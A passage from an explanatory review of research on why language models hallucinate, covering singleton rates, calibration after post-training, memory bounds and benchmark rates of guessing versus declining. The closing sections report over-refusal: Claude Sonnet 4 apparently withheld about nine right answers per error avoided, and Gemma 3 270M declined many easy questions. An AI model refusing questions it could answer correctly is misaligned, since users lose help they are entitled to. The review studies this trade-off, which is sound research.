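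The best-known result comes from T5-small, the smallest of the four transformers, on data with a singleton rate of 28%. Miao and Kearns trained it normally for two thirds of the run, then repeated 5% of the examples ten times. Hallucination fell by about 40%, but the model's accuracy on prompts stopped improving and stayed roughly where it was before the repetition. When normal training continued instead, accuracy kept improving slowly and hallucination remained high.

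The best time to repeat examples depended on the architecture. Late repetition reduced hallucination in both T5 models, while early repetition left it unchanged. In both GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%. Repeating examples at both stages helped none of the four models. Most current chatbots have the same decoder-only design as GPT-2, so the 8% to 10% reduction is probably the better guide for them. Following the advice to repeat examples at the end of training could increase their hallucination.

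Miao and Kearns think that repetition works by making the model overconfident about the repeated facts. The model then generates those facts more often, so less of its output consists of statements it can't classify as true or false. This could also make a model bring up the repeated facts when nobody wants them. Miao and Kearns compare the risk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's model that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified a single feature inside it.

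### Singletons and new discoveries

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to discoveries, which are also missing from the training text because nobody has stated them before. Kalai and Vempala assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which leaves a model almost no chance of finding a new truth. Uzunoglu and colleagues assume instead that the known facts make some unseen statements much more plausible than others. If each of these more plausible statements has a 10% chance of being true, a model that makes them will produce about nine falsehoods for every discovery.

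They tested this by training gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B further on two scientific tasks, using training sets with singleton rates from 0% to 100%. In the first task, the model received a set of chemical elements, some desired properties and an anonymized crystal structure, and had to propose the formula of a matching material. The test materials had entered a public database after the models' knowledge cutoff. With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b found the recorded formula 21.3% of the time at a singleton rate of 0% and 27.8% at 100%. Discovery also rose with the singleton rate in the second task, finding a single change to a stretch of DNA that would alter its activity in a specified way.

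Hallucination rose as discovery did when the test materials came from the same version of the database as the training data. On the newer materials, hallucination fell as discovery rose, because 98% to 99% of the model's proposals were new at every singleton rate and discoveries replaced some of the false ones. The newer materials contained a different mix of elements, and the theorem covers only the source of the training data. That restriction also matters for chatbots, since people don't ask about facts in proportion to how often they appear on the web.

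The researchers also trained with three or five passes over the same training sets. Calibration error then grew with the singleton rate, and more singletons no longer led to more discoveries. This fits their version of the theorem, in which miscalibration weakens the guarantee.

However, the study tests a looser idea than the original theorem. In the materials task, a singleton is a set of elements that occurs in only one training example, so water and hydrogen peroxide count as a repeat even though they are different substances. The researchers also set the singleton rates of small training sets themselves, rather than counting singletons in the pretraining text.

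### Counting singletons in real text

No one seems to have published a count of the facts that appear exactly once in a web-scale training corpus, partly because a computer would have to recognize each fact in any wording. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) uses a shortcut, counting a fact whenever both of its entities appear in the same sentence. For example, a sentence that names the Boeing 747 and Boeing Commercial Airplanes counts as stating who makes the aircraft. This shortcut misses facts spread over two sentences and wrongly counts sentences that mention both names for another reason.

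Such mistakes matter most for rare facts. Missing one mention hardly affects a fact with a thousand mentions, but it turns a fact with two mentions into a singleton and makes a true singleton disappear. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counted entities in two large corpora and dropped those with a count of zero, partly because the software might have failed to recognize them. The counting is also slow. For *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues needed about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores to find the entities in 2.1 terabytes of text.

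Most of the available counts are of entities, and they confirm that many entities are rare. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) searched the complete training text of OLMo, a model whose developers publish all its data, and found a few very common entities and many rare ones. In a much smaller collection of news articles, *KALA* (2022) found that more than 20,000 of 60,000 entities appeared only once.

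The theorem uses the share of mentions, though, and a third of the entities can account for much less than a third of the mentions. In the news articles, CNN alone appeared about 20,000 times, roughly as often as all the entities with a single mention combined. *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (2024) took 46 million facts from Wikidata and found that over 4 million of the 10.5 million entities, or about 40%, appeared once or twice. Each fact has a subject and an object, which makes about 92 million mentions, so the rare entities account for only about 4% to 9% of them.

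Researchers also cannot assume that counts in Wikidata match counts on the web. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compared how often entities appear in Wikidata and in Dolma, a large corpus of mostly English text, and found a correlation of only 0.29. The singleton rate probably also differs between languages. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) looked for the same kinds of fact in Dolma in 12 languages. In the languages with non-Latin scripts, most of the facts appeared very few times or never. Models still got many rare facts right in these languages, mainly by drawing on what they had learned in other languages, so a count within one language can overstate what a model is missing.

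Duplicates cause a different problem, because Good's estimate assumes independent draws. If a hundred websites copy one news story, its facts are no longer singletons, but the corpus covers no more of the world than before. The singleton rate then understates the missing mass, and removing the copies should make it more accurate. *Forking* (2026) provides a rough check on ordinary text, using short sequences of tokens instead of facts. For sequences that appeared once in training, it estimated that 70% of the next tokens in new text would be ones not yet seen after that sequence, and the true figure was 79%. The estimates for more common sequences were also too low, by 6% to 14%.

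Developers remove duplicates from training data mainly to prevent overfitting, and Miao and Kearns argue that their results challenge the assumption that this is always beneficial. But they repeated chosen examples in small training sets, which is very different from leaving accidental copies in web data. They also warn that too much repetition could make a model worse at tasks that depend on general rules, such as arithmetic.

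### Calibration before and after post-training

The theorem also assumes that base models are well calibrated. Much of the early evidence for this comes from two plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which Kalai and colleagues cite. The plots show that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. Its average score on multiple-choice questions from a set of professional and academic exams was about the same before and after, so the training seems to have changed the model's confidence more than its knowledge.

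The plots cover only multiple-choice answers, which are easier to measure than free writing. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) also measured calibration only on multiple-choice answers. When GPT-4 gave answers an average probability of 96%, they were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for answers to which GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability. The paper described the calibration of longer answers as an open research area.

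*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six models of different sizes before and after post-training on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The paper reports expected calibration error, which is calculated by sorting answers into ten groups by confidence and averaging the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups, with more weight for larger groups. The last two columns of the table are for post-trained models in their usual chat format.

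| Model | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained | Error rate, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 6.6 points | 16.7 points | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 5.7 | 10.9 | 20.7% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 4.3 | 24.2 | 27.0% |
| Qwen3, 30B | 4.0 | 13.7 | 16.8% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 6.2 | 42.1 | 41.9% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 10.3 | 24.5 | 25.5% |

Size has no clear effect on calibration in the base models. The larger model is slightly better calibrated in two families and worse in the third. After post-training, the smaller model has the larger calibration error in every family, which might suggest that small models are naturally more overconfident.

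The error rates suggest a simpler explanation. A model that was certain of every answer would have a calibration error equal to its error rate, so overconfidence can produce a larger calibration error in a model that is wrong more often. As a share of the error rate, calibration error varies far more by model family than by size. It is about half in both Llama models, 80% to 90% in both Qwen models and nearly 100% in both Gemma models.

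The chat format accounts for a small part of the overconfidence. Post-training added 13.1 points to the calibration error on average, and the chat format added another 2.7. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that the models' confidence in an answer was higher when it appeared as their own than when the user had supplied it. The average difference was 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked for the model's confidence.

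Nakkiran and colleagues still provide the best evidence on answers that models write themselves. They found that base models of all sizes are well calibrated when they answer directly, on two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. When the models reasoned before answering, they were no longer well calibrated on maths, probably because a model can't predict its final answer before it has worked through the problem.

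Nakkiran and colleagues also suggest why real base models might be calibrated despite being trained on only finite text. Developers monitor the loss on held-out text and stop training before that loss starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers often continue past that point as long as accuracy improves, which may explain why some classifiers are badly overconfident.

These measurements support the theorem's premise only indirectly, because none of them measures δ. A model could be well calibrated on a set of trivia questions and still differ from its source in how often it mentions obscure people.

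### Which kinds of training spoil calibration

Post-training methods differ in how they affect calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base model and a version trained to imitate sample answers were fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was much less well calibrated. Training to imitate samples still rewards a model for giving each answer the right probability, whereas a model trained on preferences or rewards can do well by putting all its probability on its best guess.

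Two other studies found the same pattern. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data in different ways. Imitation gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and preference training made calibration worse. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning were about 3% more accurate than those trained by imitation, but gave nearly all their answers a confidence close to 1. Accuracy rose steadily with model size, but calibration showed no consistent trend.

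An overconfident model may still hold usable information about which of its answers are right. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) recalibrated three post-trained models by adjusting a single number, the temperature. Changing the temperature spreads out or concentrates a model's probabilities without changing which answer comes first. They set it by comparing each model with its base version, without needing the correct answers. Calibration error on MMLU fell from 10.8 to 2.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B, from 16.7 to 2.4 for Qwen2.5 14B and from 23.8 to 5.2 for Gemma 3 27B.

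Correcting a model's calibration on one subject may not correct it on another. In *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-8B learned to give well-calibrated confidence on maths problems but remained badly calibrated on factual questions. Tests of calibration on facts therefore need to use factual questions.

Overconfidence is a form of miscalibration, so it also weakens the singleton bound, even though a model that becomes certain of its guesses is no more truthful than before. For post-trained models, a weak bound could mean that the model has learned to abstain, or only that it guesses the same wrong date every time.

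### What a test on a web-scale model would need

Researchers could test the bound directly on open models such as OLMo, because they can examine both the base model and its training text. They could choose one kind of fact, such as birthdays, and count how many appear only once in the training text. They could then let the base model write freely, check the dates it gives, and estimate δ by comparing its output with fresh text from the same sources. Experiments so far have measured these quantities together only in small models with artificial training sets.

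The researchers would also have to decide what counts as a fact. Das and Srivastava point out that the original framework has no independent notion of truth, and a fact is any statement that the source can produce. The web contains wrong birthdays, so a model that repeats one would be correct by the theorem's definition even though the birthday is false. Das and Srivastava expect the bound to still hold with such complications, and perhaps to become stronger.

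A large model that had stored nearly everything in its training text would test the bound better than a small one, because most of its remaining errors should be about people whose birthdays the text never gives. A small model would probably exceed the bound easily, but it would also get wrong many birthdays that the text repeats several times, so its high error rate would be weak evidence that missing facts were to blame.

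## Why limited memory produces confident errors even when abstaining is allowed

The singleton bound concerns facts that the training text leaves out. A model with limited memory can still state falsehoods when the text is complete and it is free to answer "I don't know". It could avoid this by distinguishing the claims it has learned from all others, but that also takes memory, and computer scientists worked out in the 1970s how much.

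### A record that sometimes accepts outsiders

Suppose a website needs to check whether a username is taken without storing the whole list of names. A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom described in 1970, does this with a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a name, a program runs it through several hash functions, each of which turns text into a random-looking position in the row. The program then sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check a name, it computes the name's positions again and answers "yes" only if all of those bits are 1.

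The filter always answers yes for a name on the list. It answers no for most other names, because at least one of the bits it checks is 0. Occasionally, though, the names on the list have together set all the bits for a name that nobody added, and the filter gives that name the same yes it gives a real member.

Dietzfelbinger and Pagh (2008), in *Succinct Data Structures for Retrieval and Approximate Membership*, give the minimum memory for such a record. A record allowed to wrongly accept a fraction ε of non-members needs at least log2(1/ε) bits per member, however long the names are. An error rate of 1% requires about 6.6 bits per name, and each additional bit halves the rate. A Bloom filter uses about 1.44 times the minimum.

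The minimum follows from a counting argument. Suppose each possible setting of the filter's bits accepts 1% of all possible names. The chance that a particular setting accepts all *n* names on a randomly chosen list is 0.01^n. For every possible list to have a setting that accepts it, the filter needs at least 100^n settings, which takes 6.6 × *n* bits.

A record can also store a value for each member without storing who the members are. In Dietzfelbinger and Pagh's example, the record marks each name in a collection as a girl's or a boy's, using barely more than one bit per name. It still returns "girl" or "boy" for a string that isn't in the collection. *ε-Cost Sharding* (2025) explains that this kind of record can be so small because it may return anything for strings outside the collection. Rejecting all but a fraction ε of those strings takes about log2(1/ε) extra bits per member.

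### The bits needed to tell facts from falsehoods

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, treat a language model as a record of this kind. They imagine a huge collection of plausible claims, a few of which are randomly chosen to be facts. The model sees every fact in training, and every other claim counts as false, so the singleton bound does not apply. The model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for how likely the claim is to be a fact, and it can decline to assert claims with low scores. Its only constraint is that its parameters hold a limited amount of information about which claims are facts.

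The amount it needs depends on how well its scores separate the two kinds of claim. Guo and Li measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) × log2(P(s) / Q(s))

P(s) is the share of facts that get score s, Q(s) is the share of false claims that get it, and the sum runs over all scores. If facts and false claims get the same mix of scores, the divergence is zero. If every fact scores 1, while 25% of false claims score 1 and the rest score 0, the divergence is log2(1/0.25), or 2 bits.

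Guo and Li prove that a model needs at least this many bits per fact, and that the best possible design needs hardly any more. The proof applies when there are many facts but they make up a tiny share of the plausible claims. For records that return only yes or no and never reject a member, the result reduces to the log2(1/ε) of a Bloom filter. The theorem also covers records that give graded scores or reject some members.

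### Why the false claims score as high as the facts

Suppose training applies log-loss to the scores, the same kind of loss that pretraining uses. The loss is −ln x for a fact with score x and −ln(1 − x) for a false claim with score x. A score of 0 therefore gives zero loss on a false claim but infinite loss on a fact.

Guo and Li prove that there is then only one best way to use b bits per fact. The model gives every fact the same score, gives exactly that score to a share q of the false claims, and gives all other false claims 0, where

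q = 2^(−b)

At 2 bits per fact, 25% of false claims score as high as the facts. At 3 bits the share is 12.5%, and at 10 bits it is 0.1%.

The model uses its limited memory to rule out as many false claims as it can, and gives the rest the same score as the facts. It doesn't give doubtful claims a middling score. If only false claims received that score, the model could lower it to 0 without using any more memory. If some facts received it too, they would add more to the loss than the false claims would save.

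For example, if training shows equal numbers of facts and false claims, the best shared score is 1/(1 + q), which is 0.8 at 2 bits per fact. A developer might tell the model to decline any claim that scores below a threshold. No threshold lets through only the facts, because a quarter of the false claims have the same score. A threshold of 0.5 lets through all the facts and that quarter of the false claims, while a threshold of 0.9 makes the model decline everything.

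The model's confidence in its errors depends on the ratio of facts to false claims in training. The score of 0.8 is calibrated for equal numbers of each: out of 100 facts and 100 false claims, 125 claims would get that score, and 100 of those are true. If training showed a thousand false claims for every fact, the shared score would be only 0.4%, and a sensible threshold would reject everything. The theorem is therefore a solid explanation of why a model can't distinguish some falsehoods from facts, but a weaker explanation of the high confidence, which requires training that puts a lot of weight on recognizing facts.

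### Trading false acceptance against over-refusal

A model can accept fewer false claims if it also rejects some facts, which leads to over-refusal. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, a follow-up with one author in common, give a simple formula for the trade. Converted to bits, it is

f ≥ 2^(−(b + h(a)) / a)

Here a is the share of facts the model accepts and f the share of false claims it accepts. The term h(a) = −a log2(a) − (1 − a) log2(1 − a) is never more than 1 bit. The formula gives these minimum rates of false acceptance:

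| Bits per fact | Accepting every fact | Accepting 90% of facts | Accepting 50% of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 7% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.00002% |

With 3 bits per fact, giving up half the facts cuts false acceptance about 30-fold. Part of the gain comes from having 6 bits for each remaining fact, which alone would lower the rate to 1.6%. The rest comes from choosing which facts to drop, because some sets of facts fit into the memory more easily than others.

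A developer can't get this gain by making a finished model accept fewer claims. If a model with the best scores under log-loss declined half of its high-scoring claims at random, it would lose half the facts and still accept 6.25% of false claims. To reach 0.4%, the developer would have to train the model for that balance from the start. Guo and Li show that even then, no method of accepting or rejecting claims can beat the trade-off, whether it uses the model's probabilities or a chain of checks.

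They also prove that there is no "reverse Bloom filter", which would sometimes reject members but never accept an outsider. In their setting, a model with limited memory can avoid false acceptance entirely only by declining every claim. The result depends on letting the number of possible claims grow without limit. If one claim in a million is a fact, an exact list of the facts takes about 21 bits per fact, which is a large but finite amount of memory.

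### Tests on random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li first tested the theory on random strings of 15 letters. They picked 15,145 strings to be the facts and trained small two-layer transformers to distinguish them from other random strings. The models had 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters. If each parameter stores 2 bits, the theory predicts that the models will accept about 45%, 25% and 5% of the other strings, respectively, while recognizing all the facts.

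The scores largely matched the theorem's predictions. When the facts clustered at a high score, a visible share of the false strings had the same high score. The models' scores required about 12% more bits per fact than the theoretical minimum for the losses they reached, and the models stored close to 2 bits per parameter. But when Guo and Li put little weight on errors about facts, the scores of both facts and false strings spread out, which the theorem doesn't predict. They attribute this to the architecture.

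Giving more weight to errors about facts made the models accept more false strings. In one set of runs, the false acceptance rate inferred from the losses was about 33% when both kinds of error counted equally and 40% when errors about facts counted four times as much. The weighting also reduced how much the models stored, although in theory it changes only the score. Guo and Li recommend that training emphasize rejecting false claims.

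The second test used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters, and trained it with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. The model had to recognize 10,000 invented 13-digit IDs or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs had realistic opening digits and valid check digits, so the model couldn't reject them by their form. Across 12 runs, the scores took 14% to 22% more bits than the minimum. Pretraining helped the model learn faster but didn't noticeably improve the trade-off between the two kinds of error.

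In one run, the model stored about 3.4 bits per ISBN, or 34,000 bits in total. Two billion parameters could in principle hold 4 billion bits, but the training could change only about 209,000 parameters, which held less than 0.2 bits each. The theorem depends on how much a model has stored about a particular set of facts, which can be far less than it has room for.

Both tests support the predicted shape of the errors, but they are narrow. The models only judged strings, and Guo and Li trained them directly for that task with as many false examples as true ones. A chatbot writes its own answers, and its pretraining text doesn't label claims as false.

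### What happens when a model must answer everything

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, study how limited memory affects answers instead of judgements. In their setting there are N questions, each with K possible answers, and chance decides which answer is right. A model sees the answers to M of the questions, compresses them into B bits and must then answer all N. They prove that

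error rate ≥ (M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

The first term covers questions whose answers the model saw but stored imperfectly, and the second covers questions whose answers it never saw and can only guess. δ(r) is the lowest possible error rate when each answer gets r bits of memory. It falls to zero once r reaches log2(K), where K is the number of possible answers. With ten possible answers, that is 3.3 bits.

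With 160 bits of memory and ten possible answers per question, a model can store 48 answers exactly. If it sees 500 answers and spreads its memory evenly over them, each gets 0.32 bits and the model gets at least 65% of them wrong. If it stores 48 exactly and guesses the other 452, it gets about 81% wrong. Spreading the memory therefore produces fewer errors on a test that requires an answer to every question. But it leaves no answer reliable, even when the model is allowed to abstain, whereas a model that had stored 48 exactly could answer those, decline the rest and make no errors.

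This seems to contradict Guo and Li's claim that some errors are unavoidable even with abstention. The results differ because Wang and colleagues don't count the memory needed to record which questions the model has stored. They acknowledge this and say that an exact list of 48 questions out of 5,000 would take about 390 bits. Because each answer is a single digit, that is more than twice the memory the answers themselves take.

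For their experiment, Wang and colleagues trained language models to associate invented names with random digits from 0 to 9. They used LoRA again and varied its rank, which sets the number of added parameters. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B gave the wrong digit for names it had seen in training:

| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 2,048 | 12% | 5% | 3% |
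| 8,192 | 70% | 38% | 11% |
| 28,672 | 88% | 86% | 71% |

Errors rose with the number of facts and fell with the number of added parameters. Three other models, each with about 30 billion parameters, followed the same pattern at rank 16. For names a model had never seen, about 90% of answers were wrong, as expected from guessing. Rewording the questions also revealed weakly stored facts. With 8,192 facts, one of the larger models was wrong on 33% of direct questions and 57% of paraphrased ones.

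The experiment also showed that related facts take up less memory. When 28,672 questions depended on only 2,868 independent facts, the error rate was 56%, compared with 87% when every question had its own random answer.

These models had probably not run out of memory. The 28,672 digits contain about 95,000 bits. Judging by the dimensions of Qwen3-8B, even the rank-4 version adds about 3 million parameters, so each would need to hold only 0.03 bits. Guo and Li's LoRA models held 0.17 to 0.27 bits per parameter. Too little training is a more likely cause, since each model saw a fact only 16 to 20 times, and in the biography experiments, cutting exposures to 100 had already halved capacity. Adding more parameters may simply have helped the model learn faster.

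Wang and colleagues call the rank only a stand-in for memory and don't claim a numerical match with their formula. The experiment also counted any reply without a digit as wrong, so the models had no way to abstain. It shows that a model can be unreliable about facts it has seen, but not that it must give wrong answers when allowed to decline.

### Facts compete with rules for space

The bits available for each fact also depend on what else a model has to learn. Guo and Li argue that training fills the memory with grammar and other regularities first, because these reduce the loss most, and that rare facts get whatever space is left. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 invented profiles. A model of about 253 million parameters was right about only 40% of the people who appeared four times in training. A 7-million-parameter model gave fluent but false details about nearly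 all of them.

Xu and colleagues tested the competition directly. They trained transformers with 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters on a network of invented facts, in which rules connected some facts to others, much as Carol must be Alice's grandmother if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol. They set the threshold just low enough to accept every true fact, then counted how many wrong completions of the 24,704 basic facts also passed.

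The experiment varied the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 while keeping the number of training facts the same. Models of a given size generally accepted more false claims when there were more rules to learn. Larger models accepted fewer, and with enough parameters they accepted none, even though there were about 800 million wrong completions to reject. This was possible because the set of claims was finite and the model had room for it. But each false claim changed only the last part of a true fact, so the test doesn't show how the models would respond to claims about people who weren't in their training data.

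### From single claims to whole questions

The share q applies to one claim at a time, but a question can have many wrong answers. If someone asks for the birthday of a person the model knows nothing about, the model must reject all 364 wrong dates to avoid a false answer. At 2 bits per fact, about 91 of them would score as high as a real fact. At 10 bits, q is 0.1%, but if each date is accepted or rejected independently, there is still a 30% chance that the model accepts at least one wrong date. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 15 bits per fact.

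Of the 15 bits for each person the model knows, 8.5 store the birthday and the other 6.6 are what a filter needs to reject 99% of outsiders. The filter nearly doubles the memory needed for a birthday alone, but the model needs those 6.6 bits only once per person, however much it knows about them.

As an illustration rather than a measurement, suppose a model has a billion parameters and can store 2 bits per parameter. It could store about 42 million of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, at 47.6 bits each, if it never had to detect unfamiliar names. If it used another 6.6 bits per person for a filter to detect them, it could store 37 million biographies and would mistake 1% of unfamiliar names for stored ones. With 20 bits per person for the filter, it could store about 30 million and would mistake only one unfamiliar name in a million. The error rate could never reach zero if the supply of possible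 names were unlimited, but the model could make these errors rare by storing somewhat fewer biographies.

Ordinary training may already store some of the information needed to recognize known names. A model that learns 10,000 biographies stores 14 bits per name, more than twice what the 1% filter needs. It gives almost no probability to other names, so its probabilities show which names are new to it, although it might not use them when it answers a question.

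Recognizing the person isn't always enough. A model may have stored where Adam Kalai works and what he has written but not when he was born, so his name would pass the filter and the model might still make up a date. To prevent this, it would also have to record which details it has stored about each person. A yes-or-no flag for each of the six independent details in the invented biographies would take at most six bits per person. The model has room for that too, but real knowledge is harder to flag this way because people share names and a model may have stored only part of a fact.

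These calculations show only that enough memory exists. The theorems describe the best possible use of that memory, and training may not find an arrangement that reliably filters out people the model has no facts about. The calculations still weaken the argument that a small model must make up answers. A small model stores facts about fewer people, so its filter needs fewer bits in total and the same number per person as a large model's. But a small model can't store as many facts as a large one while keeping its false acceptance rate as low.

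### Why an external database lifts the limit

All these bounds count information held in the parameters. If a model can look up a birthday in a database, the parameters don't have to store it, and the lookup can show that a person has no entry. Guo and Li, and Xu and colleagues, both draw this conclusion, and it fits what Zhao and colleagues found with models that look facts up.

*T1* (2025) makes a similar argument about calculation. A model with no rule for addition must store the whole table of sums to check whether a + b = c from memory. With a calculator it doesn't need the table, so a small model can check sums reliably.

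Even the filter could sit outside the model, where a program could consult it before the model answers. A Bloom filter for a billion names would take about 1.2 gigabytes at an error rate of 1%. But it would have to match names exactly, so it would reject a known person whose name the user had misspelled.

Wang and colleagues point out that when a model has a database, the difficulty becomes finding the right entry and checking it. The model can still search for the wrong person, misread the entry or answer from memory without searching. More parameters might help with some of these errors, but not by letting the model store more birthdays.

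## How often small and large released models guess when they do not know

In theory, a small model has enough memory to recognize most of the people it has no facts about. The largest body of evidence on whether small models decline to answer in practice comes from Li's test of factual recall, which also recorded how often each model answered wrongly or declined. Its three hardest tiers matter most here because smaller models lack nearly all the facts in them.

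### Small models at both extremes

On those three tiers, Li reports that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini gave a wrong answer to 98% to 99% of the questions they didn't get right. The reported rate was only 3% to 4% for GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, which OpenAI released later as its small models. Google's smaller Gemma models had rates of 89% to 97%, and Anthropic's Claude models averaged 11%.

Some of these figures seem to be error rates rather than wrong-answer shares. In Li's tier-by-tier results, the Claude models average an error rate of about 12% on the hard tiers but a wrong-answer share of about 18%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's share reaches 45%. The shares below are calculated from the tier-by-tier results, which makes them safer to compare. They can still be off by a few points, because the test gives half credit for some answers and Li seems to have asked some models fewer of the hard questions.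 OpenAI's models still differ widely, with shares of 98% or more for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini and 4% to 5% for GPT-5 mini and nano.

Open-weight models, whose sizes are public, show the same spread. The 25 with fewer than 10 billion parameters range from 2% for Llama 3.2 3B to nearly 100% for SmolLM2 1.7B, with a median of 69%. The 32 results for models above 200 billion parameters, counting reasoning modes separately, range from 2% for Hermes 3 to 92% for GLM-4.6, with a median of 48%. Small models guess somewhat more often on the whole, but rates vary much more within each group than between the two.

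Knowing who made a model, and when, is more informative than knowing its size. Among three models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 gave wrong answers to 4% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, Qwen3 to 56% and Ministral to 94%. This rate can also change between generations of a developer's models, even when the size stays the same. It fell from 28% in Llama 3 to 4% in Llama 3.1 for Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, and rose from 23% in Gemma 2 to 99% in Gemma 3 for Google's 27-billion-parameter model.

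A low share of wrong answers isn't always a sign of good judgement. Gemma 3 270M, one of the smallest models in the test, gave wrong answers to only 38% of the hard questions it missed. But it also gave no answer to about 41% of the questions in the easiest tier, such as what the capital of Norway is, so we can't infer much about what it knows from its refusals.

### Size within one family

Comparing models from one family removes some of the effect of differences between developers. In this table, accuracy is the average over all seven tiers, and the wrong-answer share covers only the three hardest.

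| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Wrong-answer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 24% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 32% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 39% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 52% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 20% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 33% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 40% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 47% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 17% | 69% |
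| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 34% | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 50% | 21% |
| gpt-oss | 20 billion | 44% | 87% |
| gpt-oss | 120 billion | 56% | 65% |

Accuracy rises with size in every family, but the share of wrong answers follows no common pattern. It stays low in the Llama models and high in the Gemma models, and it falls with size in Qwen 2.5 and gpt-oss.

In some of OpenAI's closed model families, larger models guess more often when they don't know the answer. OpenAI doesn't publish parameter counts, but it sells "nano" as the smallest version and "mini" as the next smallest. Of the hard questions they failed to answer correctly, GPT-5 nano and mini gave wrong answers to 4% to 5%, and the full GPT-5 to 39%. For GPT-5.4, the shares were 14% for nano, 44% for mini and 59% for the full model. In the older GPT-4o family, the share fell with size, from 68% for mini to 17% for the full model.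 GPT-5.5, the most accurate of these models, had the highest share, at 91%.

### Models guess most at the edge of what they know

Some small models seem more cautious than they are if we look only at the hardest tiers. The full results for Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-5 show which tiers each model guesses on. The declined columns cover every answer not marked right or wrong, including a few that received half credit.

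| Tier | Llama 3.2 1B: right | Wrong | Declined | GPT-5: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 8% | 5% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| 2 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 | 13% | 42% | 45% | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 | 5% | 24% | 71% | 92% | 6% | 2% |
| 5 | 0% | 6% | 94% | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| 6 | 0% | 3% | 97% | 44% | 26% | 30% |
| 7 | 0% | 4% | 96% | 17% | 31% | 52% |

The Llama model is wrong most often in the third tier, where it knows a few of the answers. By the fifth tier it knows almost none of them and declines to answer almost every question. GPT-5's knowledge extends to much later tiers, and most of its wrong answers are in the sixth and seventh. This fits OpenAI's point that a model can admit ignorance more easily when it knows nothing about a subject.

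Question wording can't explain most of the drop in the Llama model's error rate from 24% in the fourth tier to 3% in the sixth. Li's questions about computer scientists end by telling the model to say so if it doesn't know the person, but they make up similar shares of those two tiers (26% and 30%). They make up half of the fifth and seventh tiers, so the wording could have a larger effect there.

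Size does make a difference for the Llama models on third-tier questions. The 1-billion-parameter model gave wrong answers to 48% of the ones it missed, compared with 33%, 24% and 21% for the models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. So size may well affect how reliably a model recognizes that it lacks a fairly well-known fact. But the effect is modest next to the gap between families. Every Gemma 3 model with at least 1 billion parameters gave wrong answers to more than 95% of the third-tier questions it missed.

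### What declining costs

A model that declines more often may also withhold answers it would have got right. That may be why Claude Sonnet 4 scored so far below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which declined much less often. On the fifth tier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 77% right and 8% wrong, while Sonnet 4 got 15% right and 1% wrong. If Sonnet 4 held the same facts as its predecessor, it withheld about nine right answers for every error it avoided. Li's results don't support his description of the older model as bluffing where the newer one refuses.

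Nobody knows whether the newer model held the same facts as the older one. The test records a refusal but not what the model would have answered, and Anthropic may have trained the two models on different text or made them different sizes. Li says the older model's answers make it plausible that the newer one held those facts too, but don't prove it.

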